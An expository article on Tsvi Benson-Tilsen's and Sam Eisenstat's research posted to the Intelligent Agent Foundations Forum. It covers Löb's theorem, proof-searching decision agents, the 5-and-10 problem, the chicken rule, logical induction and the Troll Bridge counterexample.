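# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

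## Background: the forum, the two authors and agents that search for proofs

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was a public website for mathematical research on idealised reasoning agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that works on aligning advanced AI with human goals, built the site and maintained it until 2018. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat posted there mainly between 2014 and 2017. Much of their work concerns an agent that can read its own program, so its conclusions about what it will do help determine what it does.

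According to LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), the forum grew out of a closed email group on decision theory and posts on the group blog Less Wrong. Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, opened it with *Welcome!* (2014), before the site had a name. Anyone could read the forum, but only invited researchers could post. It launched publicly on 18 March 2015, and MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) listed eight posts from the invitation-only months, including one by Benson-Tilsen.

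Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, wrote that the site had become awkward to maintain by 2018 and that its organisers wanted researchers with other approaches to alignment in the same conversation. The AI Alignment Forum replaced the site on 29 October 2018. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, described an arrangement with MIRI to import all the old content and redirect the old web addresses. Dates on the new site can be misleading. For example, a post that Eisenstat published on 30 November 2017 appears there under November 2018.

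According to MIRI's *Our Team*, Benson-Tilsen researches the foundations of rational agency, including logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts that one has not yet worked out) and logical counterfactuals (claims about what would follow if a computation had a different output). Eisenstat has also worked on logical uncertainty, especially its analogies with Bayesian reasoning, and on decision theory. His counterexample to one kind of proof-searching agent became the Troll Bridge problem. The post with the misleading date, *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017), is a fair example of his style. It considers programs that can consult an oracle about the output probabilities of programs with access to the same oracle. It proves that one such program can reproduce every function of a certain kind that these programs compute, although a diagonal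 argument would lead one to expect a contradiction.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is the main paper on logical induction, and it thanks Eisenstat, among others, for comments and discussions. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them as proofs come in. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and it requires that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can earn unbounded profits at those prices while risking only a bounded loss.

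### Provability, Gödel and Löb

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal theory of the natural numbers: axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ". Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can code them as numbers, and facts about proofs then become facts about numbers. For any sentence φ there is therefore an arithmetical sentence □φ, which expresses that PA proves φ. Three rules govern the box:

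- If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, so one might expect PA to prove □φ → φ for every φ. Martin Löb showed in the 1950s that it almost never does. PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only where it can already prove φ outright. In symbols:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the proof in full. Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies a self-referential sentence ψ such that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Within PA, □ψ implies □(□ψ → φ) by the choice of ψ and □□ψ by the third rule, so it implies □φ by the second rule. The hypothesis of the theorem turns □φ into φ. So PA ⊢ □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, and hence PA ⊢ ψ. The first rule then gives PA ⊢ □ψ, and φ follows.

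Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. In words, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so that ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent. The theorem for PA is then:

If PA ⊬ ⊥, then PA ⊬ ¬□⊥.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses PA's consistency, so if PA proved its own consistency it would also prove ⊥. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that some particular sentence is unprovable would also be a proof of consistency. PA therefore can't prove ¬□φ for any φ.

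MIRI's *New report* (2015) says the institute is interested in Löb's theorem because the theorem matters for decision theory when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe it reasons about.

### An agent that searches for proofs

In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. Without first updating on its observations, the agent picks the policy with the best expected result given that its algorithm follows that policy.

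That leaves open what "given that its algorithm follows the policy" means when the algorithm is a fixed program with only one possible output. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) offered an answer precise enough to prove theorems about. The universe is a deterministic program U that returns a utility. The agent is a subprogram A of U and has the source code of both. It can also call a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches all PA proofs for a proof of φ stops exactly when one exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether PA ⊢ φ for any φ. An earlier version searched for proofs only up to some maximum length, which Slepnev disliked because the limit was a "magic constant" that nothing in the universe program could supply.

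Leaving out one safeguard for the moment, the agent works like this:

1. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA ⊢ A() = a → U() = u.
2. Take the action with the highest u.

If some action has no such proof, the agent gives up. In Slepnev's pseudocode, this step is "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".

### The 5-and-10 problem

Suppose the agent has only two actions, a5 and a10, and the universe U returns 5 if the agent takes a5 and 10 if it takes a10. Both facts are easy to prove from the code of U. An agent that proves them and compares the numbers takes a10. The 5-and-10 problem is that the agent described above may take a5.

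The problem is that in classical logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the agent in fact takes a5, then "if the agent takes a10, the utility is 0" and "if the agent takes a10, the utility is a million" are both true, regardless of what a10 would yield. Worse, once PA proves that the agent does not take a10, it proves every one of these conditionals, and the agent cannot tell them from the informative one. A spurious counterfactual is a proved statement "if I do a, then u" that holds only because the agent provably does not do a.

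But why would PA ever prove that the agent avoids the better action? Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out how Löb's theorem can bring this about. The argument needs an assumption about the order of the search. Say that for each action the agent tries possible utilities one after another and records the first that has a proof, that it tries 5 first for a5, and that it tries 0 first for a10. All this is in its source code, so PA can reason about it:

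1. Suppose □(A() = a5).
2. PA proves that the agent takes only one action, so □(A() ≠ a10).
3. A false antecedent makes any conditional true, so □(A() = a10 → U() = 0).
4. The agent tries 0 first for a10, so it records 0 there. For a5 it records 5, which it can prove from the code of U.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, A() = a5.

PA has now proved □(A() = a5) → A() = a5. This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so PA proves A() = a5 without any supposition. Since PA's theorems are true, the agent does take a5. Its choice relies on a conditional about a10 that is true only because the agent takes a5.

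Readers of Slepnev's post looked for ways to filter out the bad conditionals. One proposed discarding "if P, then Q" whenever its shortest proof goes through a proof of "not P". Someone replied that the formal system could be changed to lengthen some proofs and not others, so any guarantee of good behaviour would depend on details of the proof enumeration that nobody knew how to discuss formally. Another reader suggested giving the agent a tiny probability of acting at random, so that no action could be provably excluded. This would work as intended only if separate copies of the agent had correlated randomness, which is a strong assumption for the two players in a prisoner's dilemma.

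### The chicken rule

The safeguard in Slepnev's agent came from Vladimir Nesov, who had formulated it some months earlier as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It goes before the two steps above:

0. If PA ⊢ A() ≠ a for some action a, take a at once.

This is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", which commits the agent to taking any action it can prove it will not take. If the agent's formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences, the agent never has to act on this commitment. Suppose PA proved A() ≠ a for some action a, and let a be the first action for which the agent finds such a proof. The agent would then take a, so PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, there is no such proof and the rule is never triggered.

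This argument requires the theory to be sound, and consistency would not be enough. (Slepnev's post originally said "inconsistent" at this point, and he changed it to "unsound" after a reader objected.) The theory S, which adds the false axiom □⊥ to PA, is consistent by Gödel's second theorem. Yet S proves that S is inconsistent, and therefore that S proves every sentence, including A() ≠ a5. Suppose the agent uses S in place of PA and checks a5 first. S then proves that the rule fires on a5, so S proves A() = a5 and therefore A() ≠ a10. But because S is consistent, it has no proof of A() ≠ a5. The oracle answers no for a5 and yes for a10, so the agent takes a10, even though S proves A() ≠ a10.

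With PA and the rule, the 5-and-10 problem does not arise. Suppose PA proved "if A() = a10, then U() = 0". It also proves "if A() = a10, then U() = 10", so it would prove A() ≠ a10, which has just been ruled out. Each action therefore has exactly one provable utility, the correct one, and the agent takes a10. The Löbian argument fails at its last steps. The supposition □(A() = a5) still leads to □(A() ≠ a10), but the agent now plays chicken in response, before it compares any utilities.

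PA cannot prove every step of this reasoning. A proof that the rule never applies would show that certain sentences are unprovable, which PA cannot do by Gödel's second theorem. The agent's choice is a fixed mathematical fact, but the conditionals stay informative because PA cannot prove in advance what that choice will be.

Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem. One box always holds $1,000, and a second holds $1,000,000 only if a perfect predictor predicted that the agent would take only the second box. In the program U, the prediction and the choice are two calls to the same function A(). PA proves from the code of U that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. By the argument just given, it proves no other utility for either choice, so the agent takes one box. The same method handles a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents with identical payoffs. It fails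 in many games between agents with different programs or payoffs, where some actions may have no provable utility, and Slepnev declined to call the agent optimal there.

Benson-Tilsen was not happy with the rule either. An agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its source code. He nevertheless proved that, within a class of simple agents, playing chicken is the only strategy that guarantees the best available outcome.

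## Benson-Tilsen on agents that know their own search order

Benson-Tilsen dated the paper containing this theorem 22 August 2014, and MIRI released it as a technical report on 30 October. It deals with agents that lack the chicken rule, look for proofs in a simple order, and know that order. He could work out which action any such agent takes by comparing a few numbers, without searching for proofs.

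His version of the Löbian derivation for the 5-and-10 problem has nine lines, and he starred two of them:

(∗) PA ⊢ the agent finds the proof of A() = a5 → U() = 5

(∗) PA ⊢ □(A() = a5) → the agent finds the proof of A() = a10 → U() = 0

Most of the other lines require only that certain proofs exist. The starred lines require the agent to reach a particular proof before a rival one, and PA can prove that this happens only if it can prove what the search order is. The starred steps can't be valid for every order, because the same reasoning with the actions swapped would then prove A() = a10 as well, and PA would be inconsistent.

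### The model

The agent has finitely many actions a₁, …, aₙ, and it gets payoff uᵢ if it takes aᵢ. The payoff depends only on the action, so two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. The universe is also transparent, meaning that PA proves A() = aᵢ → U() = uᵢ for every action. The agent has a halting oracle, so it finds any proof that exists.

As before, the agent goes down a fixed list of possible payoffs for each action and records the first one that has a proof. Transparency guarantees that it eventually finds such a payoff, even on an infinite list. The agent then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, and ties go to the higher-numbered action.

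In a universe this simple, the agent could avoid the problem by asking what U would award an arbitrary program that takes aᵢ. Benson-Tilsen granted that this would give the right values, but he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, and those agents have to reason about their own algorithm's output.

Let fᵢ be the first payoff on the list for aᵢ. His first lemma is that the agent always records either uᵢ or fᵢ, so the other payoffs on the lists are irrelevant. Suppose the agent stops at some other value before it reaches uᵢ. PA then proves two conditionals that give different payoffs for aᵢ, so it proves A() ≠ aᵢ. PA therefore proves every conditional about aᵢ, including the one with fᵢ, so the agent would have stopped at fᵢ. PA can carry out this argument too.

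### Which action the agent takes

Say that one action's value beats another's if it is larger, or if the two are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action. Three definitions follow:

- aₖ is above aᵢ if uₖ beats uᵢ, and below it otherwise.
- aₖ dominates aᵢ if uₖ and fₖ both beat fᵢ.
- aₖ is safe if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

The main theorem is that exactly one action is safe and the agent takes it. Let aₖ be the action the agent takes. Because PA is sound, the value recorded for aₖ is its true value, uₖ.

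1. Suppose some action aᵢ dominates aₖ. Reason in PA from the assumption □(A() ≠ aₖ). Every conditional about aₖ is then provable, so the agent records fₖ for it. For aᵢ it records uᵢ or fᵢ, and both beat fₖ, so A() ≠ aₖ. PA has now proved □(A() ≠ aₖ) → A() ≠ aₖ, and by Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ aₖ. That is false, so no action dominates aₖ.
2. Suppose instead that some aᵢ is above aₖ and aₖ does not dominate it. The agent can't have recorded uᵢ, or it would have preferred aᵢ. So it recorded fᵢ, and uₖ beats fᵢ. Since aₖ still fails to dominate aᵢ, fᵢ must beat fₖ. PA can verify that the agent records fᵢ, so □(A() ≠ aₖ) again implies A() ≠ aₖ, with the same false conclusion.

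So aₖ is safe. It is the only safe action, because for any two actions, one is above the other, and if the lower one is safe, it dominates the upper one, so the upper one is not safe.

Take the 5-and-10 problem with a₁ paying 5 and a₂ paying 10. The agent's choice depends on which values it tries first:

| First values for a₁ and a₂ | Does a₁ dominate a₂? | Recorded values | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
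| 5 and 0 | Yes | 5 and 0 | a₁ | 5 |
| 0 and 0 | No | 0 and 10 | a₂ | 10 |
| 10 and 10 | No | 10 and 10 | a₂ | 10 |

The first row is the Löbian trap. In the second row, the agent does well only because of how the actions are numbered. If a₁ yielded 10 and a₂ yielded 5, the tie between the two zeros would go to the worse action, a₂ would dominate a₁, and the agent would get 5. In the third row, PA proves that the agent avoids a₁, and the agent records a spurious 10 for it. This does no harm because the genuine 10 for a₂ wins the tie.

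### The only order that always wins

An agent that knows the possible actions and payoffs, but not which payoff follows from which action, needs a search order that works in every case. Benson-Tilsen put a symbol ∞, larger than any payoff, at the head of every list. If PA proved A() ≠ aᵢ, the agent would record ∞ for aᵢ and then take some action with a recorded value of ∞. Since PA is sound, the payoff would have to be ∞, which it never is. So PA rules out no action, every recorded value is the true one, and the agent takes the best action. This amounts to the chicken rule, since an action that the agent provably avoids would get the highest possible score.

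If there is a largest possible payoff, it can replace ∞. The only false value the agent might then record is that largest payoff. It would then take an action for which it had recorded that value, and by soundness the agent would receive that payoff.

Benson-Tilsen proves as a corollary that no other choice of first values guarantees the best outcome. Suppose some list starts with an ordinary payoff that is not the largest. Let fᵢ be the lowest of the first values, counting ties as before, and pick any other action aₖ. The universe might give a payoff higher than fᵢ for aₖ, and a still higher one for aᵢ. Then uₖ and fₖ both beat fᵢ, so aₖ dominates aᵢ. The agent never takes aᵢ, even if it is the best action available.

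The last step needs a payoff larger than uₖ, which may not exist if payoffs have a maximum. In that case the corollary is false as he worded it. Let the possible payoffs be 0, 5 and 10, and let the agent try 10 first for a₁ and 5 first for a₂. Action a₂ never dominates a₁, because 5 is less than 10. Action a₁ dominates a₂ only if its payoff is 10, and then the agent loses nothing by taking it. So this order always wins too. The proof works when payoffs are unbounded.

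### From one kind of agent to all of them

On 24 November 2014 Benson-Tilsen posted a stronger result about the uniqueness of UDT in transparent universes on the forum. He had meant to describe the paper there, but wrote that the post "obsoletes that paper". The new theorem covers any agent that learns about its universe only by asking the oracle whether PA proves A() = a → U() = u. Payoffs are natural numbers, so there is no largest payoff. The agent must halt on every pattern of answers possible in a transparent universe, but its code is otherwise unrestricted.

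About each action, the oracle can answer in only two ways. It says yes to the true payoff alone or, if PA proves that the agent avoids the action, yes to every payoff. To predict the agent:

1. Suppose the oracle says yes to everything about every action, and see which action the agent's code would choose.
2. Change the answers about that action so that only its true payoff gets a yes, and see what the code would choose now.
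3. Continue until the code chooses some action for a second time. That is the action the agent really takes.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent that first tries the payoffs 5 and 0 starts by choosing a₁. After the answers about a₁ are corrected, it compares 5 with a spurious 0 and chooses a₁ again, so a₁ is its action. An agent with the chicken rule also starts with a₁ if it checks that action first, but then it sees that PA rules out a₂, so it chooses a₂. After both payoffs are corrected, it compares 5 with 10 and chooses a₂ again.

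The proof uses Löb's theorem twice. Let S be the set of actions that come up before the repetition. A preliminary lemma shows that if PA rules out one action in the sequence, it rules out every action except those that came earlier. Suppose, inside PA, that PA proves A() ∈ S. Then the oracle's answers must match one stage of the procedure, and at every stage the agent chooses a member of S. So PA proves □(A() ∈ S) → A() ∈ S, and by Löb's theorem it proves A() ∈ S. The oracle's real answers also match some stage. That stage must be the last, because at any earlier one the agent would take an action that PA proves it doesn't take, which is impossible if PA is sound.

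If the repetition comes before all the actions have had a turn, the agent avoids some action whose payoff played no part in the procedure. Raising that payoff above all the others would not change the agent's behavior, so the agent would miss the best outcome. An agent that is optimal in every simple universe must therefore follow the chicken rule, choosing at each stage an action that PA would rule out given those answers. Once all the payoffs are correct, it must take the action with the highest payoff. Only the order in which it checks the actions can vary, and that order may depend on the payoffs of actions already checked.

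Benson-Tilsen noted that the theorem does not cover agents that would run forever on some answers the oracle never actually gives, though such an agent might still be optimal. The transparency assumption also excludes universes with several agents that consult provability oracles, which he considered the most interesting. If a second agent consults such an oracle, PA can't rule out that the oracle answers yes to everything, because PA can't prove its own consistency. PA may then be unable to prove a payoff for any action.

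### Whether the agent needs a separate rule

By then Slepnev had rewritten his agent in provability logic, the modal logic of □, without the chicken step. He posted the new version under his user name as *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it 2017). This date is misleading too, since people were discussing the post by early November 2014. The agent has finitely many actions and a ranking of finitely many outcomes. It collects every provable sentence of the form "if this action, then this outcome" and takes the action paired with the highest-ranked outcome. Slepnev said in the comments that the chicken rule "is gone now" and that he couldn't remember why they had needed it.

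Fallenstein answered that the 2011 agent looked for only one utility per action, while the new one plays chicken implicitly. Abram Demski, another commenter, explained that if the agent can prove it will not take an action, it can also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, so it will want to take that action. Benson-Tilsen's paper uses the same device by putting the largest payoff at the head of every list.

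cousin_it had also claimed that the agent never proves a spurious counterfactual, and Fallenstein corrected this. Suppose there are two outcomes, 5 and 10, and the agent breaks ties in favour of a10. PA can then prove that the agent takes a10, and so it proves "if a5, then 10". The accurate claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals.

This is all consistent with the uniqueness theorem. An agent with a finite ranking of outcomes needs no separate step, and it can even avoid an action that PA rules out, provided it gets the top outcome anyway. With unbounded payoffs there is no top outcome to look for, and any agent the theorem covers must play chicken to win in every simple universe.

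The explicit rule is also useful for an agent without an oracle. *Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) describes an ordinary program that considers each action in turn and searches PA proofs in order of length. If it finds a proof that it will not take the action, it takes the action at once. Otherwise it stops at the first length that yields a proof of a payoff. If the shortest such proof has length n, PA has no proof of length n or less that the agent avoids the action. If it did, the program would find that proof and take the action, and PA could verify the run, so PA would be inconsistent. This version therefore needs PA only to be consistent, whereas the oracle version needed soundness. Nesov pointed out in a comment that the idea already existed as the chicken rule.

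### Probabilities in place of proofs

The theorems don't settle Benson-Tilsen's worry about self-editing, because they concern guarantees across many universes, and an agent deciding whether to delete the rule may know it is in one where it would do well without it. He also doubted that the rule would carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. A probabilistic version of UDT conditions on the statement "my algorithm always follows policy π" and computes the expected utility. If the agent knows too much about its own beliefs, it may give some policies probability 0, and conditioning on them is then undefined. The obvious repair is for the agent to immediately take any action it gives probability 0, but in the framework he considered, due to Paul Christiano and others, this might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal. Demski viewed the rule more favourably here, because it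 stops the agent from dividing by zero.

Benson-Tilsen took his results as weak evidence that agents which know all the logical consequences of their beliefs may have to severely limit their self-knowledge. He saw this as a reason to study logical uncertainty. Logical inductors came two years later, and the 5-and-10 problem arises for them too.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considered a series of agents that each choose 5 or 10 and receive a tenth of that number. Each agent consults a logical inductor and takes whichever action has the higher expected utility. Suppose one trader in the inductor's market starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts that put the expected utility at about 0.5 if the agent chooses 5 and about 0 if it chooses 10. The agent then chooses 5. The contracts about 5 are accurate, and the contracts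 about 10 are void because the agent didn't choose 10. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round, so the agents may go on choosing 5 forever.

A reader suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum before each decision. Eisenstat replied that this would not help, because the bad trader loses money only if agents sometimes take the 10, not if the market merely expects that they might.

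Garrabrant treated exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule. An agent that explores takes any action whose probability falls below a small threshold ε. The agents then learn to take the 10 nearly all the time. But an agent that makes many decisions may do something disastrous while exploring. Exploration can also lead an agent to learn the worse action. If the utility is changed to (A + 100p)/1000, where A is the number chosen and p is the probability that the inductor gave to the 5, an agent that reliably takes the 5 gets about 0.105, and one that reliably takes the 10 gets about 0.01. But when the agent explores, p stays the same whichever number it takes, so the 10 always looks slightly better, and the agent learns to take it.

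In the comments Slepnev repeated that agents with a halting oracle don't need the chicken rule, and suggested that the trouble came from the approximation. Eisenstat agreed that in the simple example, an inductor that respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to whatever has a proof by then would take the 10. But he was interested in problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. He thought those would need new ideas.

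Benson-Tilsen had posted one proposal of this kind in 2016, on training Garrabrant inductors (another name for logical inductors) to predict counterfactuals. He credited the ideas to Garrabrant, himself and possibly others. Each agent in a sequence chooses a single action and has no observations. An ordinary inductor has one set of beliefs at a time, but here the traders receive a possible action as input, and the market produces a separate set of beliefs for each action. The agent uses these beliefs to calculate each action's expected utility.

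To train the market, the agent computes what all its predecessors did. It then scores the traders on the predictions they made when their input was the action the predecessor took. Over time the market becomes good at predicting what follows from actual actions. The agent doesn't score predictions about the other actions, so a trader could undervalue the 10 indefinitely without penalty, as in Garrabrant's example. Benson-Tilsen expected that spurious counterfactuals would probably affect the scheme, and he offered it only as a natural baseline.

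## Eisenstat's counterexample and the Troll Bridge argument

Spurious counterfactuals are hard to filter out because PA proves them just as it proves the informative ones. At a MIRI workshop on decision theory in May 2015, Garrabrant suggested comparing the lengths of the proofs. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. This fits the 5-and-10 problem, where a short proof from the code of U shows that a10 yields 10, while a proof that a10 yields 0 has to go through a proof that the agent avoids a10.

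Garrabrant deliberately kept the conjecture informal. He did not fix a proof system, and for now "much shorter" could mean half as long. He had only examples of a "legitimate counterfactual consequence", such as Newcomb's problem, where "the box is empty" is a consequence of "I take both boxes" whatever the speaker actually does. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false and began calling it the "Trolljecture" after repeatedly failing to find a counterexample, but Eisenstat soon found one.

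### The counterexample

He described it first in a comment and then, in a simpler form, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The universe offers two actions:

- Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not.
- Action 2 pays 5.

The agent takes action 1 if PA ⊢ A() = 1 → U() = 10, and otherwise takes action 2. It doesn't need to search further, because action 2 clearly gives a utility of 5.

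Anyone who trusts PA would expect action 1 to pay 10. Yet PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. To see this, let T be PA plus the assumption that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0, and reason in T:

1. Action 1 pays something other than 0 only if PA is consistent. So PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds. So □(A() = 1 → U() = 10).
3. PA can verify a successful search and work out what the agent then does. So □(A() = 1).
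4. It follows that □(A() = 1 and U() = 10). In other words, PA proves the assumption that T adds to it.
5. Since PA is consistent, it does not also refute that assumption. So T is consistent.

T has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the added assumption, which means PA ⊢ A() = 1 → U() = 0.

PA does not prove the opposite conditional, A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0. Adding the false axiom □⊥ to PA gives a consistent theory. This theory proves that PA proves everything, and therefore that the agent's search succeeds and the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. If PA proved A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0, the theory would be inconsistent.

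Only one of the two conditionals has a proof, so under the conjecture "U() = 0" is a legitimate consequence of taking action 1. The inconsistency of PA is also a consequence, because action 1 gives 0 only if PA is inconsistent. The agent actually takes action 2 and gets 5. But PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1, since PA with □⊥ added proves that the agent takes it. The conditional about action 1 is therefore not spurious in the sense used so far, and the chicken rule cannot remove it.

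Eisenstat traced the problem to the second step of the proof, which infers from the action that the search succeeded. Because the search causes the action, this inference runs from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but it is not what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent took action 1. He compared it with causal reasoning in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows from causes to effects. To find what would happen if a variable had another value, one cuts the arrows leading into it, so that the change affects only variables downstream. Eisenstat's point was that logic does not yet have a good counterpart to this operation.

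Eisenstat also gave a version in which both proofs exist. This answers the possible objection that the conjecture compares two proofs and that one of them does not exist in the original example. In this version, the agent searches only proofs of length up to n. The argument that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only in proportion to log n. PA can now also prove A() = 1 → U() = 10, with a proof that works through the whole search, shows that it fails and concludes that the agent takes action 2. But every proof of this statement is longer than n. If one were no longer than n, the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA would then prove that action 1 yields both 0 and 10.

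In his first comment, Eisenstat considered whether counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. Someone who knows that PA is consistent would say that action 1 pays 10, while someone who reasons only in PA might say something else. This didn't satisfy him, because a reasoner who lacks information should be uncertain, but PA proves that action 1 would pay 0. Fallenstein replied with an older example in which action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays 0. An agent with the chicken rule takes action 2 there too, and PA proves that action 1 would have paid 0.

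*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revised the conjecture by changing its starting assumptions. It added two axioms to PA, that PA is consistent and that A() = 1. The resulting theory is inconsistent, so it proves everything, but some proofs are much shorter than others. U() = 10 follows directly from the code, while proving U() = 0 seems to require Gödel's second theorem. This gives the right answer in Eisenstat's example, but he found a counterexample to the revised conjecture as well. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction.

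### The troll and the bridge

The example became better known as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than a safe crossing but better than an explosion. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) credits Eisenstat with all the results and most of the informal observations. Demski thought the story was Benson-Tilsen's but was not sure.

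In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. The payoffs have the same order as in Eisenstat's universe:

| | Eisenstat's universe | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, PA consistent | 10 | 10 |
| Safe action | 5 | 0 |
| Risky action, PA inconsistent | 0 | −10 |

Demski's agent compares the payoffs it can prove for each action, but Eisenstat's simpler agent is enough for the argument. It crosses if PA proves that crossing pays 10, and otherwise it stays off the bridge. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then U() = −10", and reason in PA:

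1. Suppose □C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10.
4. Crossing cannot pay both 10 and −10, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA can also verify the successful search, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
6. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So U() = −10.
7. Dropping the supposition that the agent crosses, we get C.

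This proves □C → C, so PA proves C by Löb's theorem. The agent finds no proof that crossing yields 10, and it does not cross.

Demski's post introduces the first two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the comments that this step is not valid in general, because Löb's theorem requires □C → C to be a theorem of PA, not just to follow from a further assumption. The order above avoids the problem. Another commenter supplied the fifth step, which the post had left out.

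Demski objected to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed, since the agent then seems to treat crossing as a way of making PA inconsistent. He did not object to its decision not to cross. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot cross a bridge that is safe only if PA is consistent, because it cannot prove that PA is consistent.

### An agent that weighs risks

An agent that works with probabilities should be able to do better. Demski described one whose probability distribution P gives probability 0 to whatever its logic refutes:

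- If P(cross) = 0, it crosses.
- If P(not cross) = 0, it does not cross.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility conditional on taking it, and in a tie it does not cross.

The first two rules are a probabilistic form of the chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent's reason for crossing is that P(cross) = 0, much as Fallenstein's universe penalised the agent for playing chicken.

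The same kind of proof works. Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing has utility −10, and suppose the agent crosses. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever is provable, so it can't have chosen to cross for the higher expected utility. It must have crossed because P(cross) = 0, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if it is provable that crossing has utility −10, then crossing does have utility −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing has utility −10, so the agent does not cross.

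The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose an explosion costs only 0.000001. An agent that considered an explosion as likely as a safe crossing would value crossing at about 5 and should cross. Demski's agent still refuses, because it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, however low the probability it gives to the event that would set off the troll. Demski considered this refusal an outright mistake, though he did not think the same of the proof-based agent's caution.

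The mistake is relevant to a long dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. Causal decision theory recommends the action whose effects have the highest expected utility, and ignores whatever the action merely indicates. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, but smoking does no harm. Evidential theory seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Demski came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would make the agent cross and also make the troll blow up the bridge.

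An agent cannot learn by exploring that the bridge is safe, because the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random, which does not count as crossing for a good reason. Once the agent has a proof that crossing yields −10, it can cross only by exploring or because P(cross) = 0, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. The Löbian argument therefore still works. An agent that learned only from rewards, without logical reasoning, could succeed if it started out confident enough that crossing was good. It would cross deliberately, get 10 and keep crossing.

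Demski wrote that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 every round, until it found the Löbian proof and stopped. He left out the proof, and this claim is less secure than the others. Paul Christiano had doubted the argument in the comments on Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), and suggested asking what happens if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth is trying to make the agent cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a proof appears, the trader is out of the market at once. He could see how the argument might fail if prices only converge quickly, though that would have surprised him.

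### Whether the reasoning is really a mistake

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the proof-based agent made perfect sense. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and so must have proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that this was not obviously pathological, and compared the agent with a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces mate in four. The player reasons that only bad players sacrifice the queen and that bad players would botch the next moves, so the sacrifice would fail. The player rejects a winning move because making it would be a sign of playing badly.

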